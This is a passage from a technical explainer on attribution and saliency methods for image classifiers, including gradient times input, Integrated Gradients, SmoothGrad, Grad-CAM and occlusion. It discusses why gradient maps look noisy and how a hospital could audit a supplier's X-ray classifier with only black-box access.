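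In a deep network the derivative changes as the pixel changes. Ancona and colleagues show that single-pixel occlusion with a zero fill equals xᵢ times the average derivative as pixel i goes from zero to its actual value, with the other pixels held fixed. Gradient times input uses only the derivative at the actual value. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs max(0, x − 10). At x = 11 the output and the derivative are both 1, so gradient times input gives x an attribution of 11, although setting x to zero lowers the output by only 1. As x rises past 10, the attribution jumps from zero to about 10, while the output barely changes.

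Joint effects between pixels are another source of error. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) splits the score into parts proportional to each pixel alone, parts that are nonlinear in a single pixel, and parts that depend on several pixels together. Gradient times input keeps only the proportional parts.

Gradient times input also depends on which brightness the network receives as zero. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is zero, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly finds the ball. Developers often subtract an average brightness from every image first, which makes zero a shade of grey. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment in which researchers shifted every image by a constant and adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the shift. The predictions and gradients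 stayed the same, but explanations changed. Gradient times input changes because the same gradient now multiplies a different number.

### Saturation

The toy classifier from the section on occlusion, with score min(1, a + b), shows a more serious problem. To take derivatives, we allow each patch any brightness between 0 and 1. When a = b = 1, the sum is 2 and the score is saturated, meaning that dimming either patch slightly leaves it at its cap of 1. The derivative is therefore zero for a, b and the irrelevant patch c, and multiplying by the input still gives zero.

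Shrikumar and colleagues correctly argue that occlusion and gradients both fail on a small network of this kind, but they fail for different reasons. Occlusion misses a because b duplicates it, while the gradient can fail even without a duplicate. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives an example with a single input x and the score 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, although the score depends only on x. Occlusion detects this dependence because setting x to zero lowers the score by 1.

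Using the logit removes the flatness that comes from the sigmoid, but not flatness inside the network.

### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues get around saturation by collecting derivatives on the way to the image as well as at the image itself. The auditor chooses a baseline x′, an image meant to contain no evidence, such as an all-black one, and fades from it to the real image x in a straight line. For each pixel, Integrated Gradients averages the derivative over the fade and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

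IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the score and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

In the toy classifier, the fade starts from all zeros, so both patches have brightness α and their sum is 2α. The score is below the cap until α reaches 0.5, so the derivative with respect to a is 1 before that point and 0 after it. The average is 0.5, so a gets 0.5. By the same calculation, b gets 0.5 and c gets 0. These values add up to 1, which is the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score. This property, called completeness, holds for any network whose score is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere.

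Software replaces the integral with an average over m equally spaced steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, summed over k = 1, …, m

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the true difference. The auditor can check the total because, by completeness, it should equal that difference. With five steps, the toy classifier's derivative is 1 at the first two steps and 0 at the other three. Each patch gets 0.4, and the total of 0.8 is less than the true difference of 1, so the auditor knows to use more steps.

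The classifier that needs both patches has score a × b, so its derivative with respect to a is α during the fade, which again averages 0.5. Integrated Gradients therefore gives 0.5 to each patch in both classifiers and, like RISE, cannot distinguish duplicates from patches that work only as a pair.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the score is min(x₁, x₂), with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller input throughout the fade. Another method, which adds the inputs one at a time and averages over both orders, gives each half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, but they also argue that theirs is the only method of its type with certain desirable properties. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the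 Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from other sets of properties.

The baseline affects this map much as the fill affects an occlusion map. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no content of its own, such as a black image for photographs. But, as with a fill, areas that already match the baseline get low values even if the classifier relies on them. With a black baseline, this would happen to the dark air around a collapsed lung. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists other common choices, including the average image, a blurred copy and samples from the training data.

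Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, also uses a baseline but needs no fade. It compares each unit's output on the image with its output on the baseline and carries the differences back through the layers in a single pass. For min(1, a + b), it also gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT maps depend partly on a network's internal wiring, so two networks with identical outputs for every possible image can get different maps.

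### SmoothGrad

Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative at a pixel can swing sharply between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad averages the swings out. It adds random noise to the image n times, makes a gradient map M of each noisy copy and takes the mean:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

Each εᵢ is a fresh set of normally distributed noise values, one per input number. Smilkov and colleagues suggest a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

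SmoothGrad still measures the effect of slight changes, averaged over a small neighbourhood, so it does little about saturation. In the toy classifier with 15% noise, a noisy copy has a nonzero derivative only if the noise brings a + b down from 2 to below 1, which happens in about one in a million copies. Smilkov and colleagues also combine the averaging with Integrated Gradients, which deals with saturation separately.

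### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*, stops the backward pass at a late layer instead of continuing to the pixels. A convolutional layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids that each record how strongly one learned feature appears at each place in the image. Features in early layers are things like edges, while those in late layers can correspond to parts of objects. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, with Z cells, and y is the logit, the method has two steps:

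1. Give each feature map a weight, the average derivative of the logit over its cells: αₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ, summed over all cells (i, j).
2. Add up the feature maps with those weights and set negative results to zero: L = max(0, Σ αₖAᵏ), summed over k.

Suppose one feature in the pneumonia classifier responds to metal, with a weight of 0.5 and a value of 3 in the corner cell. A second responds to haze, with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 2 over the lower left lung. A third responds to clear lung, with a weight of −0.3 and a value of 2 over the right lung. If the features don't overlap, the corner gets 1.5, the lower left lung 0.4 and the right lung −0.6, which the method sets to 0. The auditor can run the method on −y to see the evidence against pneumonia.

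Some networks end by averaging each feature map and taking a weighted sum of the averages. Every cell of a feature map then has the same derivative, so averaging in step 1 loses nothing. Before Grad-CAM removes the negative values, the cells of its map add up to the logit, apart from a constant. In other networks, averaging can lose a lot of information. If metal raises the score in the corner but lowers it over the chest, the two effects may cancel, leaving the metal feature with a weight near zero and the token with no highlight. LayerCAM, a variant described in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026), a review of Grad-CAM and related methods, avoids this by using the positive derivatives cell by cell.

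The map can't show more detail than the feature maps. In VGG, a convolutional network that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 × 14 cells, so each cell corresponds to a 16 × 16 pixel square in an image 224 pixels wide. Software enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the image, so a small token becomes a soft blob that may spread over the shoulder beside it. The blob's edges come from the enlargement and carry no information. Each cell also depends on an area of the image larger than its own square, because every convolution mixes in neighbouring cells.

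An earlier layer has a finer grid, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps from earlier layers were much worse at separating one class from another. To add detail, they multiply the enlarged map by a pixel-level gradient map. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM alone located the cat, and the combined map also showed the stripes that distinguish a tiger cat.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

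A vision transformer ends with a list of numbers for each image patch, called a token, instead of convolutional feature maps. Software can arrange the patch tokens in their original positions and treat each number in the list as a feature map. In the standard design, however, the network computes its answer from one extra token, the class token. This token receives information from the patches through attention, a step in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others. After the last attention step, the patch tokens no longer affect the answer, so the derivatives of the score with respect to them are all zero, and so is a Grad-CAM map computed from them.

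Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, had to deal with this when they compared attribution methods on eight networks. For the standard transformer, they used the tokens entering the last block, where the patches can still influence the class token. Several newer transformers have no class token and end in a spatial grid that Grad-CAM can use directly, but this grid is often coarser, with 7 × 7 cells that are each 32 pixels wide.

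The position of a bright cell is also less reliable in a transformer. A convolutional cell mixes in information from nearby, so a strong response usually has a cause in roughly the same place. Attention can bring information to a patch from anywhere in the image in one step, so a bright cell over the lung may contain information about the corner. The problem was clearest in EfficientViT, a transformer whose form of attention needs less compute. On the larger of the two versions tested, Grad-CAM's brightest point fell within the box around the object no more often than a random point would. Nishankar and colleagues found that the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied across the grid about half as much as in Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows and on which Grad-CAM located objects well. They conclude that the wide-ranging attention spreads the features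 out and leaves the map with a sharp peak in the wrong place. They measured the variation on only 20 images, so this explanation is plausible but not settled.

### What each method needs, and what can block it

| Method | What it needs from the model | What the auditor has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Derivatives at the input | The class, and logit or probability |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives at the input | The same, and which brightness counts as zero |
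| Integrated Gradients | Derivatives at the input, for a series of faded images | A baseline and the number of steps |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at the input, for a series of noisy images | The noise level and the number of copies |
| Grad-CAM | The values and derivatives at an internal layer that keeps the image's layout | The layer |

The first four methods work on both convolutional networks and transformers. DeepLIFT and other methods that replace the derivative with their own rules need a rule for every kind of layer. Nishankar and colleagues report that a standard program for one such method failed to run on any of the newer transformers they tested.

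Even with the model file, an auditor may not get usable derivatives. If the model ends in a threshold, outputting 1 for a probability above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, its derivative is zero almost everywhere. The auditor can instead take the derivative of the score just before the threshold, if the file still exposes that score.

Quantisation is harder to undo. Developers often round a network's numbers to a small set of values, such as 8-bit integers, so that it runs faster on cheap hardware. If they round only the weights, the gradient still works, because the score varies smoothly with the image. If the network also rounds its intermediate values, the score is flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps, so the true gradient gives a blank map. An engineer can make the backward pass ignore the rounding, or ask the supplier for the unquantised version, but either way the map describes a slightly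 different classifier from the one the hospital will use. The auditor should at least check that the two classifiers give nearly the same scores on the hospital's own X-rays.

A compiled model is a program built to run the forward pass quickly on particular hardware. It usually has no backward pass, and the compiler may have merged the layer Grad-CAM needs with others. If the file still lists the operations and weights, an engineer may be able to rebuild the network in ordinary training software. If the compiled model exposes the output of a late layer but no derivatives, a relative of Grad-CAM may still work. Eshghi and colleagues describe Score-CAM, which enlarges each feature map, uses it as a mask on the image and takes the resulting score as that map's weight.

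A gradient map often leaves out the effects of preprocessing. Before an X-ray reaches the network, the supplier's software may crop it to the lungs or adjust the contrast to suit the brightest and darkest areas. These steps often have no useful derivative, so the auditor computes the gradient with respect to the processed image. If a bright metal token makes the software darken the rest of the film, the token affects every pixel the network sees, but the map attributes that effect to the lungs and none of it to the token. Covering the token in the original file before uploading it captures the effect, because the software then adjusts the contrast without the metal.

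## Why gradient maps look noisy, and whether the noise matters

A plain gradient map of the hospital's X-ray would probably look like television static, with bright pixels scattered over the lungs, the ribs and the empty background, many of them next to pixels with values close to zero. An occlusion map of the same X-ray would show a few soft blobs, which are much easier to read. If the speckle is an artefact, the auditor should remove it, but if it correctly describes the classifier, removing it hides part of how the classifier behaves. Researchers have proposed several causes for the speckle, with evidence of varying strength.

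### Derivatives that jump between near-identical images

Smilkov and colleagues moved in a straight line from one image to another that looked the same to a person, and plotted the derivatives of the score with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values. The derivatives changed considerably along the way, and SmoothGrad is designed to average out these swings. They probably occur because ReLU units switch on or off along the line, which makes the derivative jump. Ordinary training does not penalize large jumps.

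Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (*The Shattered Gradients Problem*, 2017) studied how jumps in the gradient build up with depth. They built small networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. The derivative changed gradually from one input to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers it resembled white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

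"The Shattered Gradients Problem" proves that in a simplified network with random weights and L layers, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every unit along it is on. Suppose half the units in each layer are on for any one input, and a quarter are on for both inputs. Then (1/2)^L of the paths contribute to each gradient and (1/4)^L contribute to both, so the two gradients share a fraction (1/2)^L of their paths, or about one in a thousand when the network has ten layers.

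Many modern networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. With suitable rescaling, skip connections slow the decay in correlation to roughly 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.7, depending on how much the network scales down each layer's contribution.

This analysis applies to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the shattering to lessen during training. It also compares gradients at different images, whereas speckle is a contrast between neighbouring pixels in one image. It therefore explains better why a slight change to the X-ray can change the map than why a single map looks like static.

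### Features the classifier does not need

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) attribute the noise to features that are irrelevant to the classification but still pass through the network. A ReLU unit blocks negative values and passes positive ones, whether or not the feature is useful. If a patch of plain background produces positive values in every layer, the backward pass can reach its pixels and give them nonzero derivatives. Small gradients in late layers can also grow as the backward pass multiplies them layer by layer.

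In a test on 100 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, Kim and colleagues switched off a network's internal features for either the object or the background. Switching off object features reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class far more than switching off background features did. Yet background features seemed to be active about as often as object features, although the researchers judged this by eye.

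In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues replaced the top left corner of every training image with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels and trained a new network. The patch contained no information about the class, but the gradient maps still had nonzero values there. They conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful. However, a nonzero derivative means that changing the pixel would change the score, so the network responded to the patch. When they measured the effect, they used the same patch in every image, and training does not push a network to ignore a patch that never varies. The experiment shows that a gradient map can highlight pixels that are useless for the task, but not that it highlights pixels the network ignores.

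Rectified Gradient reduces this noise by letting the derivative through a unit only if the unit's output times its derivative is high enough compared with the rest of the layer. The maps have almost no background speckle, but the threshold also changes which features appear in them. On a photograph of a butterfly, a threshold between the 80th and 90th percentiles left flowers and grass in the map along with the butterfly. Above the 95th percentile, only the spots on the wing stood out. An auditor who raises the threshold to get a cleaner map could therefore remove the evidence of a shortcut.

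Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and colleagues (2026) propose a different cause in *SaliencyDecor*. They argue that when several internal features carry the same information, the gradient spreads across all of them and blurs the map. They trained networks to keep features uncorrelated and got cleaner maps. But the training also hid pixels with small gradients and required the network to give the same answer without them. Their accuracy comparison is the only one that tests decorrelation alone, so it is unclear which part of the training made the maps cleaner.

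### Max-pooling, striding and the Fourier measure

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2024) traces much of the speckle to the way convolutional networks shrink their feature maps. Max-pooling divides a feature map into small blocks, such as 2 × 2 cells, and keeps the largest value in each. In the backward pass, the cell with the largest value receives the whole derivative and the other three receive zero. Average-pooling keeps the mean instead, so each cell receives a quarter of the derivative. Several rounds of max-pooling leave the derivative concentrated in scattered cells. Striding, in which a filter skips positions as it moves, can add a checkerboard pattern because some cells contribute to more filter positions than others.

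Muzellec and colleagues measured speckle with the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into waves. Gradual changes across the image appear as low frequencies, and differences from pixel to pixel as high ones. They averaged the strength of each frequency over all directions and over the maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, then fitted a straight line to the result. The more steeply the line falls, the smoother the maps are. On ResNet50, maps from gradient methods contained more high-frequency content than maps from occlusion methods, with Grad-CAM in between.

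As the gradient passed backwards through the network, its high-frequency content jumped at each pooling step and stayed fairly steady between steps. Replacing max-pooling and strided convolutions with average-pooling clearly reduced this content. An untrained ResNet50 showed the same jumps as a trained one, so this part of the speckle comes from the network's design rather than its training. VGG16 gave similar results, and moving its pooling window one cell at a time also reduced the speckle.

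### Filtering the gradient

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before the attribution method builds its map. The best cut-off differs between networks and between methods. They tried a range of values on 1,280 ImageNet photographs and kept the one with the highest faithfulness, which they define as the insertion score minus the deletion score. Insertion adds pixels in the order the map ranks them, and a higher score is better. The table gives faithfulness for ResNet50 on 1,280 other photographs.

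| Method | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – |
| Sliding-window occlusion | 0.20 | – |
| RISE | 0.41 | – |

Filtering brings SmoothGrad close to RISE, with almost no extra computation. The table is also evidence against the idea that occlusion is generally more faithful. Sliding-window occlusion beats the plain gradient by only 0.02, less than the typical variation between photographs. In another table in the same paper, it scores 0.17, slightly lower than the plain gradient. Petsiuk and colleagues had already found that RISE did better than Grad-CAM, and Grad-CAM better than the sliding window, on the same type of network. RISE's advantage seems to come from hiding many combinations of regions, since the sliding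 window also makes smooth maps but does badly.

Muzellec and colleagues caution that occlusion methods may do well partly because they resemble the deletion test, which also hides pixels. A gradient, by contrast, comes from a network trained only to classify. The resemblance could exaggerate RISE's lead, although it did not help sliding-window occlusion much.

The filter's gains also need cautious interpretation, because the same score was used to choose the cut-off and to judge the result. Using separate photographs for the two steps prevents the cut-off from fitting particular images, but it could still suit the peculiarities of the score. Muzellec and colleagues tested random maps to check whether smoothness alone produces a higher score. A single soft blob in a random place scored −0.018, and the same blob's pixels scattered over the image scored 0.041, so smoothness alone did not raise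 the score.

A roughly correct map may still gain from smoothing, because a connected piece of an object is easier to recognise than the same number of scattered pixels. The results with random noise as the fill are consistent with this. Filtering the plain gradient raised the insertion score from 0.27 to 0.37 but slightly worsened the deletion score, from 0.08 to 0.09. The filtered map was therefore better at finding regions that let the network recognise the object, but not at finding pixels whose removal hurt recognition. SmoothGrad's overall gain also shrank with this fill, from 0.14 to 0.03.

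The benefit was smaller on a vision transformer, which has no max-pooling. The filter raised the plain gradient's score only from 0.09 to 0.10 and SmoothGrad's from 0.11 to 0.17, while RISE scored 0.18. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that speckle in transformers may have a different cause. On ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, the plain gradient's score rose from −0.01 to 0.06, but Integrated Gradients fell from 0.11 to 0.07. A filter that worked on ResNet50 therefore may not help with the hospital's classifier.

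SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly different images, while the filter averages it over neighbouring pixels in one image. This difference may be why they work well together. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, a 2018 paper, argues that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, and describes its result as the plain gradient plus terms made from higher derivatives. If the score is a smooth function, both descriptions fit the same average. In a ReLU network, the higher derivatives of the logit are zero except where the gradient jumps, and there they do not exist, so it is more useful to describe SmoothGrad as an average.

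SmoothGrad also adds some noise of its own. *AdaptGrad* (2024) notes that the random changes push some pixels outside the valid brightness range. When the noise level is 20% of that range, it estimates the resulting share of noise in the maps at up to 12.6%. X-rays are especially prone to this because about half the noisy copies of a completely black pixel would fall below the valid range.

### An artefact or a true report

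Backpropagation computes the derivatives correctly, although calling the speckle an artefact suggests otherwise. Even with max-pooling, the cell with the largest value in each block is the only one whose slight change would affect the output. The disagreement over the speckle is about which changes to the image matter.

If four neighbouring pixels have derivatives 3, −3, 3 and −3, brightening all four by one unit changes the score by 3 − 3 + 3 − 3 = 0. Brightening the first and third by one unit while darkening the other two by the same amount changes it by 12. A plain gradient map without signs shows four bright pixels, which is correct because the score is sensitive to the second change. A filter that averages the four derivatives gives zero, which is also correct because the score does not respond to the first change.

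Muzellec and colleagues argue that the high frequencies contain little information. In their test, the gradient with those frequencies filtered out predicted the effect of small changes to the image almost as well as the original gradient. Shuffled gradients, random noise and zeros did much worse. But a filtered gradient cannot predict the effect of a change that alternates from pixel to pixel, because the filter has removed that frequency.

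Networks can be extremely sensitive to such small changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, used the gradient to find the small pixel changes that would most damage ordinary classifiers' accuracy. On ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 1.6%. The speckle is relevant evidence if the hospital wants to know whether image compression or scanner noise could alter a diagnosis, although random noise usually does less harm than changes chosen to cause errors.

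Removing the metal token darkens a whole group of pixels, so a filtered map, which reflects broader changes, is closer to what the auditor wants. But it can miss fine detail. In one of Muzellec and colleagues' examples, the best cut-off was ten waves across the image, so in an image 224 pixels wide, the shortest remaining wave is about 22 pixels long. Suppose the classifier recognises the letter on the token by its edges, with positive derivatives along the strokes and negative ones beside them. Averaging over that distance could cancel most of these derivatives and leave that corner of the map dark. A cut-off chosen on photographs of large objects may therefore work poorly on an X-ray with a small marker.

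The order of filtering and dropping the signs matters for the same reason. If software drops the signs before filtering, derivatives of 3 and −3 average to 3 instead of cancelling. The resulting map shows how sensitive the classifier is to each area, including to fine patterns within it, and the auditor can compare it with a map filtered before the signs are dropped. For SmoothGrad on ResNet50, filtering the finished map scored 0.32 and filtering the gradients scored 0.37, while for the plain gradient both scored 0.28.

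Whether the speckle reflects real features of the model or a limit of the method is still an open question. Bacha and George (2025) do not settle it in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, where they apply SmoothGrad to make their maps more visually appealing.

### Training a classifier to have cleaner maps

Bhusal and colleagues tried to get clean maps through adversarial training, which repeatedly finds small image changes that make the network fail and trains it on the altered images. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under attack from 4.8% to 54.3%. The maps also became more concentrated. Their Gini index, which is higher when fewer pixels hold most of the total, rose from 0.49 to 0.68 for the plain gradient. On ImageNette, accuracy under attack reached only 12.2%, and the index barely moved, from 0.51 to 0.53.

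These results suggest that speckle partly reflects the networks' real sensitivity to small changes in the input. The compared networks had the same design, so pooling cannot explain the difference, and the maps changed most where this sensitivity fell sharply. The evidence is limited because the Gini index measures concentration, not speckle itself.

The more concentrated maps produced by adversarial training were less stable in one respect. They changed more relative to changes in the logits, and the measure of this rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10. To counter this, Bhusal and colleagues added a block that blurs the feature maps inside the network. The block lowered the measure from 13.12 to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, but only to 2.54 on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network still did better on both datasets.

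One explanation for the instability of gradient maps is curvature, meaning how quickly the slope of the score changes. For a single-layer model with score H(w·x), the gradient is H′(w·x) × w. Between nearby images x and x′, it can change by at most the largest value of |H″| times ‖w‖² times the distance between the images, so low curvature guarantees a stable map. But in this model the map always has the pattern of w and only its overall strength changes, so the model doesn't explain how speckle can shift from place to place.

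In a study with 65 participants, people rated the maps from the blurred networks as more sufficient and trustworthy, but these ratings measure plausibility. The hospital's auditor cannot use the method, for the same reason that ruled out retraining on masked images. If retraining removed the dependence on the token, the auditor would see a clean map of the new network and wrongly clear the one the hospital is buying. Accuracy on ImageNette also fell from 96.3% to 70.8% with adversarial training and to 66.6% with the added blur. A supplier might accept that loss in a future product, which the hospital would then need to audit separately.

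### Why occlusion maps look smooth

Occlusion maps look cleaner than gradient maps, but much of their smoothness comes from how the method works. Petsiuk and colleagues compared RISE with sliding-window occlusion that used a 64-pixel window and a stride of 8. With these settings, all the pixels in an 8 × 8 block away from the edges lie under the same 64 windows, so they get identical values. A pixel 8 positions to the side shares 56 of those windows. Even a classifier that returned a random number for every query would therefore produce a map of soft blobs.

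Enlarged masks make RISE maps smooth, but the maps also contain sampling noise. Petsiuk and colleagues show maps that highlight background as well as the important features, and they attribute this partly to sampling. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of masks, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

In the earlier example of five duplicate patches, the useful patches scored about 0.03 higher than an irrelevant one. With 4,000 hard-edged masks that each keep half the patches, the standard error for the irrelevant patch is about 0.016, so the gap is only about twice the noise. Most of that noise arises because the masks happen to keep some patches more often than others. If the auditor subtracts the average score from each score before weighting the masks, the standard error falls to about 0.004, with no extra queries. Subtracting the average from the finished map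 would remove the baseline but leave the noise.

Sampling noise in RISE is harder to recognise than gradient speckle. The errors are about as wide as the mask cells, so a random blob over the lung can look like a patch of disease. The auditor can make a second map with new random masks and distrust any blob that moves or disappears. This check will not detect errors caused by the black fill, because they recur in every run.

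## Why occlusion still works when the supplier keeps the weights

An occlusion map needs only the classifier's scores for the original X-ray and its edited copies. The hospital's auditor makes the copies, and the supplier's server returns the scores. The supplier can therefore keep the weights and gradients secret without preventing the audit.

This works under four conditions:

- The supplier lets the auditor send altered images.
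- The model that answers is the one the hospital will use, and it stays the same throughout the audit.
- Each answer includes a score precise enough to show a change.
- The supplier allows enough queries.

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) lists similar assumptions behind methods that alter the input, and adds that the model must respond to altered data as it does to real data. This assumption can fail when the altered images look strange, the problem noted earlier.

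### Altered images and hidden preprocessing

Occlusion is impossible if a contract restricts uploads to unedited X-rays of real patients, or if occluded images fail the upload software's quality check. Rawal and colleagues' method, Rule of Thumb, uses only answers the model has already given. It fits a formula that adds up one contribution from each input feature, and it randomly leaves features out during fitting so that the formula also works with partial information. A feature's contribution is how much knowing it should change a guess about the model's answer. In one demonstration, the method highlighted the parts of pet photographs that best predicted whether GPT-4o-mini, a commercial model, would answer "cat" or "dog".

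The hospital could apply this method to its archive, but a feature can predict an answer without affecting it. Suppose a classifier for collapsed lung bases its answers only on the lung itself. Chest drains would still help to predict those answers, because patients with drains tend to have collapsed lungs. To find out whether the drain has any effect, the hospital has to cover it in the image and query the model again.

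If the supplier accepts altered images, its software may still process them before the network receives them. If it shrinks an X-ray from 2,240 pixels wide to 224, a window meant to be 32 pixels wide in the network's input must be 320 pixels wide in the original file. If the software crops the X-ray to the lungs, covering a token outside the crop produces a drop of zero, which is correct because the network never receives the token.

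Automatic contrast adjustment is harder to deal with because a pure black or white square can widen the file's brightness range, which makes the software change the contrast everywhere else. The drop in the score then reflects both the loss of the covered region and the change to the rest of the X-ray. A fill within the original brightness range makes this less likely. Casper and colleagues point out that an auditor with black-box access can't study a system's input and output filters separately from the rest of it. This limitation matters less to a hospital buying the whole product than to an engineer trying to repair it.

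### Updates during the audit

A supplier can replace the model on its server without telling anyone. If that happens while the auditor is making an occlusion map, some of the scores come from one model and some from another, and the difference between the models can look like the effect of a mask. The auditor can detect most updates by sending the same unedited X-rays at the start, at regular intervals and at the end. Some systems give slightly different scores for the same image even without an update, so the auditor should first send one X-ray several times to measure this variation. If the scores for the unedited X-rays later change by more than that, the auditor has to discard the map.

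An update after the audit is a bigger problem because the hospital will be using a model that nobody has audited. Brundage and colleagues, writing about large general-purpose systems, warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions their findings depend on, and they want the findings to lapse when important conditions no longer hold. The hospital's contract could require the supplier to provide a version number with every score and notice of every update. The auditor could then repeat the token test on each new version.

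A supplier could also treat test queries differently from ordinary ones, and black-box access alone cannot rule this out.

### Rounded scores, short lists and bare labels

If the supplier rounds probabilities to two decimals, each one can be off by 0.005, and the difference between two can be off by 0.01. The rounding error is much larger on the logit scale when the classifier is confident. A reported probability of 0.99 could be anything from 0.985 to 0.995, or 4.18 to 5.29 in logits, while a reported 0.50 covers only −0.02 to 0.02 in logits. Small effects are therefore easiest to see in X-rays with probabilities near 0.5. Rounding does less harm to RISE, which averages thousands of scores, as long as the scores vary by more than one rounding step.

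A classifier with many classes may return only its top five, and hiding part of the image can push the class of interest off the list. The auditor can still calculate an upper limit on its probability. Suppose "cow" had a probability of 0.40 and disappears from the list when the auditor hides the grass. The five returned probabilities are 0.50, 0.20, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.06, which add up to 0.96. "Cow" can then have at most 0.04, so its probability fell by at least 0.36.

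*Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021) describes a method that works even on systems that return only a label. It scores each region of an image by its "responsibility" for the label. To score a region, the method looks for a set of other regions that the auditor can hide, in any combination, without changing the label, but that does change the label when hidden together with the region being scored. If the smallest such set contains k regions, the region's responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If no such set exists, it is zero.

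Suppose the toy classifiers label an image positive when the score is at least 0.5. With the score min(1, a + b), hiding b leaves the label positive, but hiding a as well makes it negative. The smallest set for a is therefore b alone, and a has a responsibility of 1/2, as does b. With the score a × b, hiding either patch changes the label, so each has a responsibility of 1. The irrelevant patch c has a responsibility of zero in both cases. An auditor who sees only labels can therefore distinguish duplicates from patches that work only as a pair, provided they try the right combinations.

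Trying every combination of pixels is impossible. Chockler and colleagues divide the image into four regions, which gives 15 ways of hiding one or more of them. They then subdivide only the regions with some responsibility, and average the results over several random divisions of the image. The method assumes that the most important pixels lie in the most important regions, which they report was true in their experiments.

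A label changes only when the classifier's score crosses the threshold, so the auditor can detect smaller effects by covering the token on many X-rays and counting the changed labels. Suppose that covering it on 1,000 X-rays changes 40 answers from "pneumonia" to "no pneumonia" and 5 the other way, while covering the opposite corner changes 6 to "no pneumonia" and 5 to "pneumonia". The token then probably pushes the classifier towards "pneumonia". Nearly all the evidence comes from X-rays with scores close to the threshold, so the count shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

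RISE also works with labels alone. The auditor records 1 for each mask that leaves the answer at "pneumonia" and 0 for the rest. A pixel's value is then roughly how often the answer stays "pneumonia" when that pixel is visible. If the answer stays the same under nearly every mask, the map is blank, and the auditor has to hide more of the image.

### Limits on queries

Testing the token takes two queries per X-ray, a map with 49 separate windows takes 50, and a RISE map takes thousands. If the supplier allows 1,000 queries a day, a RISE map with 4,000 masks takes four days, and the supplier may update the model during that time. The auditor could test the token on 500 X-rays in one day, so a strict limit can prevent a broad search for unknown shortcuts while still allowing a test of a known one.

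Contract terms can be a bigger obstacle than technical limits. A supplier may forbid customers to automate queries or publish test results. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it signs, so that is the time to ask for unrounded scores, permission to send altered images and enough queries.

### Why suppliers withhold gradients

Gradients can reveal the model that produced them. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) shows this most simply for a linear classifier. The derivative of the classifier's score with respect to each pixel is that pixel's weight, so a single gradient contains the whole model apart from any constant term. If the classifier returns the gradient of a probability p instead, dividing by p(1 − p) recovers the weights.

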